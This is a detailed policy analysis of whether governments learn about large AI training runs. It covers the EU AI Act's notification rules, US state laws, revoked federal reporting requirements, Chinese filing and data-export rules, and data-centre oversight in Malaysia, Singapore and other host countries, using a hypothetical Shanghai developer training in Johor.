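| Trigger | Model passes the threshold, or will pass it | Release, risk from internal use, or a safety incident | Activity in New York, or a safety incident |
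| Deadline | Two weeks | Before release; every three months for internal risks; 15 days for incidents | Before the activity; 72 hours for incidents |
| Recipient | European Commission | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Territorial reach | Companies anywhere, if the model is on the EU market | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operated in New York |
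| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### What developers must tell the European Commission

The AI Act calls the company that places a model on the market its "provider." A cloud company that only rents out the servers is not a provider in this sense and has none of these duties. The Act applies to the model's provider wherever it is established, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*.

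The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk," meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will.

Developers usually know how much computing power a training run will need before they start, because they have to reserve it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

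If the Shanghai developer used 8,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at 40 percent utilization, the run would pass 10^25 operations on day 17 and reach 3 × 10^25 on day 49. Even if the developer waited until the model had passed the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by about day 31, with more than two weeks of training left.

The notification must include the estimated training compute, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer calculated it. The Commission's list of required information does not include the cloud provider, the chips or the country where the servers are. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can request more details. Developers must also keep technical documentation of the training process, computational resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

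Developers count all operations equally, whatever their precision. They also count the computing power used to generate private synthetic training data, including any they later discard. They can leave out exploratory experiments and safety tests. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, which matters for a model near the threshold but not for one at three times that level.

A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model does not carry systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as carrying systemic risk.

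A company from outside the EU must also appoint an authorized representative there before it places the model on the market. The representative is the AI Office's contact in Europe. Under Article 54, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why if it thinks the developer is breaking the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also order a company to recall a model from the market.

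A developer becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market, which happens after training, but the notification may be due before training. The Commission deals with this by looking at the developer's plans. Its guidelines refer to companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A developer that intends to sell in Europe should therefore notify the Commission early. One that decides to enter Europe a year after training could reasonably argue that it had no duty until then, and the Commission would have trouble proving that the developer had planned the launch from the start.

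### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) summarizes the four main duties that California's SB 53 creates. Large developers must publish a framework for managing the risks of their models. Developers must also publish a report before they make a new model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

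None of these duties requires a developer to report that a training run has begun. The closest one applies only to large developers, who must send California officials summaries of catastrophic risks from a model's internal use. Officials could learn from such a summary about a powerful model that the public has never heard of, but only after the developer has something to assess. Developers must also report certain incidents within 15 days, including injuries caused by loss of control of a model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

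MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that New York's final law covers the same models as California's. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its owners. This is closer to registering a company than to reporting a training run. The penalty figures in the table come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

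The Malaysian run would need to be more than three times as large to come under either law. At 3 × 10^26 operations, it would take about 107 days on 36,000 B200s, the number ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia. The Shanghai developer would then meet California's definition of a frontier developer, which depends on training compute, not location. If its revenue was also high enough, the law as written would require it to send California its internal risk summaries, even if it never released the model.

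California would struggle to enforce SB 53 against a company with no business in the state, because American courts can generally hear a case only if the defendant has some connection to the state. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and a penalty of $1 million is small compared with the cost of a large training run. New York's disclosure duty would not apply unless the developer trained, deployed or operated the model there. Any duty under Illinois's SB 315 would be similarly hard to enforce against a foreign company that does no business in Illinois.

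### The federal reports that no longer exist

For about a year, the federal government had a way to learn about training runs directly from developers. Section 4.2(a) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, dual-use foundation models. These companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

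The order's provisional thresholds covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also covered any cluster of machines in one data center that had very fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed in September of that year to require regular reports. Every quarter, an American company would have had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about any run of more than 10^26 operations or any cluster above the threshold, including those it planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about American industry.

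President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. For now, even an American company that trains a very large model in Virginia has no general duty to report it to the federal government. Another administration could try to revive the reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, though Congress must periodically renew that law's powers.

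The old reporting requirements would not have covered the Malaysian run anyway. The September 2024 proposal applied only to US persons, and the Shanghai developer is not one. An American company that owned the servers might have had to report the cluster, but 8,000 B200s peak at about 1.8 × 10^19 operations a second at 16-bit precision, less than a fifth of the reporting threshold. The cluster would be well below it even at 8-bit precision.

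The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did not fill the gap. It is voluntary, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and its signatories are American companies. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would, if enacted, create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

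### One run in Malaysia, with three possible endings

If the Shanghai developer completes its run of 3 × 10^25 operations in a Chinese cloud provider's Malaysian region, its own reporting duties depend on what it does with the model. Someone in the supply chain would need an American license for the Nvidia chips, but that requirement is separate from any duty to report the run.

| Use of the model | Duty to the European Commission | When |
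|---|---|---|
| Research inside the company | None | Never |
| Internal use that a service for Europeans depends on | Probably the same as for an EU launch | Probably the same |
| Launch in the EU | Notify, appoint a representative, manage risks, report incidents | Notify within two weeks of a high estimate; appoint before launch; report incidents without undue delay |
| Open release of the weights, including in the EU | Same as for an EU launch | Same |

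If researchers in Shanghai use the model only for their own experiments, the developer has not placed it on the EU market and has nothing to report. The AI Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A Chinese video app that used the model to decide which European users to ban would probably be covered, even if users never interacted with the model directly. The guidelines do not specify whether the third parties must be in Europe, but presumably they must, since the Act concerns the European market.

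A developer can also use an internal model to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total includes the compute the larger "parent" model used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent. The Shanghai developer could therefore keep its large model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, in-house, use it to train a smaller one whose total stays below 10^25, and sell the smaller one in Europe. The Commission might never hear about the Malaysian run unless it asked where the smaller model's abilities came from.

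The Shanghai developer places the model on the EU market if it sells customers there access over the internet, releases an app to them, or offers the model through a cloud region in Frankfurt or Paris. It would still have the reporting duties if Alibaba Cloud merely hosted the model. If Alibaba had commissioned the model and sold it under its own name, Alibaba would have them instead.

A developer that had planned an EU launch from the start should have notified the Commission around the time the run began. It would need a representative before the launch, and afterwards would have to keep assessing the model and report serious incidents. The Commission considers serious incidents to include cyberattacks on the model, theft of its weights, and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

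These duties can still apply when a developer sells its model only outside Europe. If a Singapore company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the Shanghai developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. If the developer has done so, the Singapore company becomes the provider. A contract clause could therefore move the duties from the company that trained the model to one that may know little about the training.

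**The developer releases the weights openly.** Publishing the weights where Europeans can download them counts as placing the model on the market, even if the download is free. Developers of open models are normally exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from appointing a representative, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. An open release of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore brings the same duties as a paid service.

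The developer could try to exclude Europe in the license. Tencent's community license for several of its Hunyuan models already excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The Commission accepts a clear exclusion when another company builds the model into a product, but its guidelines do not address a license that forbids use in Europe while people there can still download the model. An order to recall an open model would also have little effect once thousands of people had copies.

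### The same run on an American cloud

Suppose only one thing changes, and an American company owns and operates the Malaysian data center. The developer's duties in Europe stay the same because they do not depend on who owns the servers. The state laws still do not apply to a run of this size. The IaaS proposal would require the cloud provider to report the run to Commerce, but the proposal is not law.

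Under the export rules, the American company's supplier does not need the separate license for shipments to Malaysia, but renting 8,000 B200s to a Chinese developer still requires one. At present, the provider's nationality therefore affects how easily it can get the chips, but does not create a duty to report the training run.

In practice, American officials can question an American company more easily than a foreign one. They can subpoena it at home and punish it if it lies. They could also make reporting a condition of its license, which would be easier to enforce against a company whose executives and bank accounts are in the United States. These are ways for the government to ask about a run it already suspects, and a company does not have to volunteer anything if nobody asks.

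Replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would not change the European duties either. A developer that wants to sell in the EU must notify the Commission of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP training run whether it uses Huawei Ascends in Inner Mongolia or Nvidia B200s in Johor.

### What the developer must file in China

Chinese filing rules mainly concern the content that AI services generate for the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Most chatbots fall into this category.

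The measures set no compute threshold, and they exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The Shanghai developer would therefore have no filing duty under the measures if it kept its model internal or sold it only in Europe. It would have to file if it also ran a public chatbot in China. It is less clear whether releasing the model's weights would require filing, because publishing them is not obviously a service.

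If the developer launches the model in China, the requirements are the same whether it trained the model in Malaysia or in Guizhou. Officials can make the developer explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. They may learn about a Malaysian training run this way, but only at the launch stage, possibly months after training ended.

China's data export rules could give Chinese authorities early notice of an overseas training run. A Chinese company needs the regulator's approval before it sends "important data" abroad, or personal information about more than a million people. The rules cover hard drives carried onto a plane as well as files sent over a network, so the engineers who took training data to Kuala Lumpur would have needed approval if their data was of this kind. Regulators would learn from an application that the data was leaving China and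 who would receive it, but the developer would not have to state how many computing operations it planned to run. A developer training a model on public web pages might not need to apply.

The regulator publishes lists of the AI services that have completed the filing, and any Western government can read them. The lists identify the services and the companies behind them, but don't show how much compute a model took or where it was trained.

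### Whether Chinese developers comply with the EU rules

There is little public evidence that any Chinese developer has notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk. This does not necessarily mean that any of them has broken the law, because DeepSeek's V3, Alibaba's largest open Qwen3 model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 are all below the EU threshold. Their developers also released all three before 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give companies until August 2027 to bring models from before that date into compliance.

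Newer and larger Chinese models would be a better test, but their developers rarely publish enough to calculate the training compute. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A Chinese model on that list would be good evidence that its developer had notified the Commission or that the Commission had identified the model itself.

Chinese developers have mostly stayed away from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a relatively simple way to show that they are following the Act. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported 29 signatories in the spring of 2026 and noted that Chinese developers were missing. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

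Companies can legally decline to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Meta has. But those that don't sign have to explain to the AI Office how they comply with the AI Act by other means, and can expect more questions from it. The Commission would treat these explanations as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba or DeepSeek has sent one.

The Commission began asking formal questions in late August 2026. On 1 September it confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but would not name them or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said several Chinese companies were among them, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports.

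About 10 of the requests dealt with safety and went to companies with the most advanced models, and about 20 dealt with copyright and training data, according to Virkkunen's account in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq's article puts the number of companies in this group alone at more than 30, but that may be the total for both groups.

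Virkkunen did not say which kind the Chinese companies received. If they were in the copyright group, they had failed to publish a document required even for small open models, although the 2027 deadline may excuse some of them. If they were in the safety group, the Commission apparently considers their models among the most advanced in Europe. Either way, the Commission believes the AI Act applies to them.

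The companies' replies are not public, and there appears to be no known fine against a Chinese developer. The Commission has individually named only American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The Commission has more influence over some Chinese developers than others. Alibaba has a growing cloud business in Europe, so it has a lot to lose from a fine or an order to withdraw a model. A start-up that trains in Johor and uploads its weights from Shanghai may have no office, representative or bank account in the EU. It would have the same legal duties as Alibaba, but the Commission would have trouble notifying it of a fine.

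## Who else could require customer checks or training reports

A government can regulate any data center on its territory, whoever owns it. Malaysia, for example, has the authority to order every operator in Johor, including Alibaba and Tencent, to report large training runs. No such requirement is publicly known in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Any special rules these governments have for AI data centers mostly concern smuggled chips and electricity.

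### What the host governments require

The table lists the main known measures that could affect a Chinese-owned cloud region, apart from ordinary business law.

| Host | Movement of chips | Disclosure and customer checks | Cooperation with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permit to export or transship American AI chips | Planned law on chip imports, power use and large customers | Will say which facilities have particular chips, if asked |
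| Singapore | General controls on strategic goods | Government tracks chips in local data centers | Helps US officials make checks |
| Indonesia | No special permit known | Minister urges operators to check customers and workloads | Wants talks |
| Thailand | Customs checks against re-export | Screening by power, water and local benefit | Wants talks |
| UAE | No Emirati permit known; US rules determine who gets advanced chips | None known | Has committed to preventing diversion |
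| Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, apart from the terms of US licenses |

Malaysia is the most important host, because Johor has nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to probable Chinese tenants. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* dates the requirement to July 2026, probably by mistake, since other reports also give 2025. The permit is meant to stop smuggling and doesn't affect rentals, because the chips stay in Johor.

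On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a broader plan. Data center operators would have to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much power they use, where their facilities are, who runs them, and who their largest cloud customers are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. If Alibaba rented a hall from a Malaysian company, the government would probably learn Alibaba's name, but a Shanghai developer renting from Alibaba could stay out of the records.

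The government expects to put a data center bill before parliament in 2027. Johari acknowledged in late November that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst at MBSB Research told The Straits Times that this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose those details and most had signed confidentiality agreements.

Johari also said that the disclosure requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls. He presumably meant Nvidia's chips, in which case the requirement would not cover Huawei's Ascend chips. But BIS claims that Ascends are subject to US export law too, so Malaysia will have to decide whether to accept that claim.

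Malaysia has told its data centers to comply with the remote access rule and intends to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington clarifies the requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Johari has offered to tell US officials which facilities have particular GPUs. It is unclear whether operators will have to provide serial numbers or admit inspectors.

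Renting chips to a Chinese company does not appear to be an offense in Malaysia. On 12 November, Johari said he could not see which law would justify investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, if it had bought the GPUs for its own data centers (bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Malaysian agencies have since started checking the company, but the government says its concern is re-export.

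Singapore seems to know more about the chips on its territory. "We know exactly how they are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He offered to help American officials carry out checks there, as Singapore did when BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025. Such an inventory shows which data center has a chip, but Wong did not say whether the government also knows who rents it.

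Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act governs the transfer and brokering of sensitive goods. A minister told parliament in February 2025 that the government is not legally obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but expects companies to take them into account (CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*).

Singapore has not always received much help from the American side in return. It began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested in the company. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said that the American server maker Supermicro had given investigators very little information, and that Singapore had told its US counterparts about the difficulty (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). A host country that gets so little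 help with its own investigation may be less willing to send Washington regular reports.

Indonesia has come closest to asking about training. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, first responded to the American rule by saying that Indonesia's use of AI chips broke no international law and that the country was nonaligned, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). Ten days later she urged data center operators to find out who their customers were and what they used the computing power for. JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) calls the second part "Know Your Customer's Workload." For now this is only encouragement, as Hafid did not announce a compute threshold, a reporting form or a penalty.

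Thailand's investment board and customs department have worked together since May 2026 to stop companies re-exporting Nvidia chips to China. The country's other rules deal with scarce electricity and water. In November the cabinet approved a framework that sorts data centers into seven classes by power use and directs those above 20 megawatts to industrial zones, according to UDN's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局*. Large projects must also provide a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht per megawatt reserved, and get it back as they use the power (The Nation Thailand's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows*).

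None of this gives the Thai government information about who trains models. But a government that allocates electricity could get that information simply by making customer disclosure a condition of the power connection. It could apply the same condition to Chinese clouds, American clouds and local telecom companies, whatever chips they use.

In the UAE, the most important known conditions come from the US government. The US rule of July 2026 lets the Emirati company G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced American chips without a license until 6 April 2027. To continue after that, they must have become "U.S. companies" or obtained a new approval from BIS. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export control specialists said they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it.

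BIS considers a company's compliance record and capabilities when it decides on these approvals, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. BIS could therefore ask G42 how it checks its customers. Alibaba's Dubai region is not on the list of approved companies, so this would not provide information about a training run there on chips Alibaba already has.

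Saudi Arabia is building data centers on a similar scale. Humain, a state-owned AI company, wants more than six gigawatts of capacity by 2034, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). It is unclear what the kingdom asks data centers to disclose about their customers, or whether it would treat Huawei's Riyadh region differently from Humain.

### What an operator can see

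A cloud provider may not know enough about what a customer is doing to meet Indonesia's request, but it can learn a good deal from its own records without opening the customer's files.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment | Who signed the contract | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Owners | Whether a Chinese company controls the customer | What the customer will do with the chips |
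| Number of chips and rental period | The most computing the customer could do | How much it actually does |
| Electricity, chip load and network traffic | How hard the chips work and whether they work together | Whether the job produces a new model |

A customer who rents 2,000 of Nvidia's B200s for 90 days could train a model above the EU's threshold, because the chips would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. Even if the chips ran at their full 8-bit speed without pausing, they would perform only about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 on this cluster from the contract alone.

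Usage records help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer users' questions. In a typical large training run, all the chips work on one job at a fairly steady load for weeks and constantly exchange results. A chatbot's load rises and falls with the time of day, and small groups of chips can answer questions independently. A provider that sees thousands of chips working together at a steady load all night has good reason to ask the customer about it.

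This pattern does not prove that a customer is training a model, because a company that generates training data with a finished model can also keep its chips busy around the clock. Some training methods alternate between having the model produce answers and adjusting its weights, so part of the run looks like ordinary use. A provider that rented out whole machines and let the customer control all the software on them would also see less, though it could still measure electricity use and much of the network traffic.

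A landlord knows even less, because a tenant's power use does not show which chips it has. By Tom's Hardware's figures, an H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and a B200 of 1,000. If a tenant's chips drew 10 megawatts, they could be about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would have 60 percent more computing power in total. The landlord would also have to guess how much of the electricity went to processors, memory and networking equipment, and chips do not always draw their rated power.

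Knowing who a customer is does little to show whether it is training a model. ByteDance might use the same number of chips to recommend videos, run a chatbot or train its next model, and a provider that has correctly identified ByteDance and all its owners still does not know which. A small, little-known company could also be training a large model for someone else.

Tan points out that customers can also mislead a provider by using shell companies to hide their ownership and virtual private networks to hide their location. If a developer rents a tenth of its chips from each of ten operators, each operator's records will cover only a tenth of the training run, even if they are accurate. An authority would need to obtain all ten sets of records and recognize that the customers were connected. The developer knows the total, so the simplest rule would require the developer to declare it to each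 operator. Each operator's records would then provide a check on whether its own part of the declaration is plausible.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over cloud services by redefining "exports" to include remote access to controlled technology. The Act itself would not require a license or a training report. BIS would have to write rules under it, and providers would then have to verify that their customers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. BIS could punish providers in the United States or abroad that failed to comply.

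The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill in January 2026, which the Senate has not yet approved. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, a commentary from early December, Chen expects Congress to pass stricter chip legislation and lists this bill as a candidate. Little time is left, because the bill will have to start again in the next Congress if it has not passed when the current one ends in early January.

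The remote access rule already does part of what the bill's supporters wanted. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for its control over existing foreign rentals and let it regulate rentals inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. Tan argues for closing both gaps together, since a rule that covers only foreign data centers encourages Chinese companies to rent from American ones.

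Industry groups and foreign governments object to giving Washington such broad power over a service that crosses borders. Ordinary customers use the cloud to store files and stream films, and few have anything to do with frontier AI. BIS could respond by writing narrow rules. Tan suggests covering only chips that already need an export license, starting with companies on the Entity List, and reviewing other applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models.

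Tan's threshold would be much higher than the one BIS chose in November. A cluster that can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days has roughly 43 times the capacity that the remote access rule allows without a license. The higher threshold would exempt many ordinary rentals, but a developer could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 without reaching it.

### Whether to restrict rentals at all

The argument for restricting rentals is that an American rule that stops a Chinese company from buying a chip achieves little if the company can rent the same chip in Jakarta. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. After BIS issued the November rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would close loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's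 *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, require the physical chip, but training a frontier model or analyzing intelligence does not. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in other countries. Supporters also argue that cheap access to American chips helps Chinese developers take customers from American competitors.

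The case for regulating rentals is strong if one accepts the purpose of the chip controls. Rentals supply a large part of China's AI computing power, so exempting them would have left a large gap in the controls. Critics mostly accept this reasoning but say the drawbacks of closing the gap outweigh the benefits.

Operators in Southeast Asia that built data centers for Chinese customers may now lose those customers and their revenue, but the region as a whole could recover. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand there to remain strong but shift toward American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*.

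Local operators have a better complaint. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecom company, needs a license for new Nvidia chips even though its AI cloud serves only Singapore, mainly public agencies and researchers. An American-owned competitor in the same building may not need one (The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*). Nvidia's pause in server deliveries also hurts operators with no Chinese customers. In late November, the company stopped authorizing deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

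Chinese retaliation seems the most serious objection. When the United States extended export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, though American tariffs were also a reason. The two governments later suspended these measures for a year. China could do serious damage by repeating the tactic, because it makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry needs, and American companies cannot quickly replace the supply. Its foreign ministry has called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, Global News reports.

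Tan presents the argument that Washington can bargain with the threat of cloud restrictions only until it imposes them. Supporters of the restrictions reply that limiting rentals makes chip licenses more valuable to China, which gives Washington something else to trade. The argument also looks too strong now, because BIS reviews rentals case by case and can approve more when relations improve and fewer when they get worse.

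American intelligence agencies can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If Chinese developers leave those providers, the agencies could lose information about what they are building. This is a reasonable argument against restricting rentals inside the United States. It is weaker against restricting the rentals that BIS targeted in November, because most of those were with Indonesian, Malaysian or Japanese companies, which are harder for the US government to monitor.

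Critics also warn that restrictions will push data centers toward Chinese chips, though Huawei's shortage makes that unlikely on a large scale for now.

None of these objections applies strongly to a reporting requirement. A Malaysian operator that had to report a large training run could keep its Chinese customer and the revenue, and the government receiving the report would learn more about Chinese developers. Beijing would probably still object if the report went to Washington, and some developers would leave to protect their secrets, as critics of the IaaS proposal predicted. But a report costs an operator much less than a refused license, so it is odd that the American debate since 2025 has been almost entirely about refusing access.

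### Conditions in chip licenses

BIS could require training reports without a new law by attaching conditions to the licenses that suppliers now need to ship advanced chips to most operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. A condition could require the operator to get a declaration from any customer that uses more than, say, 2,000 chips as one cluster for over a month. The declaration would state whether the customer was training a model and how many operations it planned. The operator would keep usage records and pass the declaration to BIS.

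BIS could make customer checks a license condition even for chips that are already installed, because operators with large Chinese customers need a license by February to keep serving them. BIS has already set a customer-check condition for H200 sales to China.

BIS might not be able to keep up with the paperwork. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the bureau already stretched thin checking hardware shipments. The condition would also bind only companies that need a license. It would not cover a Japanese operator or an American-owned data center in Johor if they had no large Chinese customer, or an operator using Ascend chips without regard to American law.

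The first problem is manageable because the market is concentrated. If a few sites in Johor have most of the capacity that Chinese companies rent, BIS could learn a lot from perhaps a dozen licenses. The second problem is harder because a developer that wants to avoid reporting would look for operators that do not need a license.

### Location checks in chips

Several proposals in Congress would make it harder to move chips secretly. The Chip Security Act would require the destination of high-end chips to be verified before export approval, according to Chen. Another Senate proposal would have Commerce track chips to make sure nobody diverts them.

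A server at a known location can help verify where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometers from the server. A chip moved from Johor to Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but could not make it seem nearer, unless another device could answer in its place.

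Such a check could have helped show where Megaspeed's boxed servers ended up. It would also give Malaysia a better inventory than electricity bills can. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable verification would need physical audits or some way to track individual processors.

A location check would only have confirmed that INF Tech's chips were in Jakarta, as their paperwork stated. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," said Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, on 1 December (The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). The other half is who can use the chip from abroad, and that has to come from the operator's customer records. Location checks could support those records by showing that the chips an operator claims to rent out are in its building, but they could not show that anyone was training a model.

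### A common standard among host states

If only Malaysia required training reports, developers could move to Thailand or Kazakhstan. A common standard would prevent this within the countries that adopted it. It could set the same ownership checks, the same cluster size above which an operator must ask about training, and the same official to receive the answer. It would also let operators give every supplier the same file.

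Such a group has begun to form. On 15 November 2026, the United States announced the San Francisco Declaration with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). They plan five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. Helberg has since said that Washington wants Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres."

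Neither the declaration nor Helberg's remarks mention reports of training runs. A bigger problem is that Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Saudi Arabia did not sign. The Institute for Progress forecast in October that about three quarters of China's overseas AI computing power would be in Southeast Asia by the end of 2026, and a standard adopted in Singapore but not in Johor, Malaysia, would miss most of that computing power. Indonesia emphasizes its nonalignment, and Thailand's investment board wants to stay neutral between Washington and Beijing, so both countries may hesitate to join a US-led group.

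A standard that Southeast Asian governments wrote themselves and applied to every customer might be easier to adopt. Under it, a Malaysian operator would ask an American developer the same questions as a Chinese one and report to the Malaysian government. An MBSB Research analyst has already called for a secure and confidential reporting mechanism in Malaysia to identify facilities affected by the American rule. The US government could encourage such a standard through its chip licenses, but it would not automatically see the reports, and a host government might agree to collect them only on that condition.

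### Reports between Washington and Beijing

All these methods depend on someone outside China renting out or supplying the chips. But a reciprocal agreement between the United States and China could cover every large training run by a Chinese or American developer, including one on Huawei Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia. Each government would require its own developers to report runs above a threshold, then give the other government an agreed summary, perhaps only the developer's name, the number of operations and the dates.

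In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a more modest step, an emergency mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet operating in mid-November, when Bessent said the two sides would also discuss how to share methods of testing advanced models, according to VOA. Neither proposal is known to include reports on training, and an incident warning would normally come after something has gone wrong.

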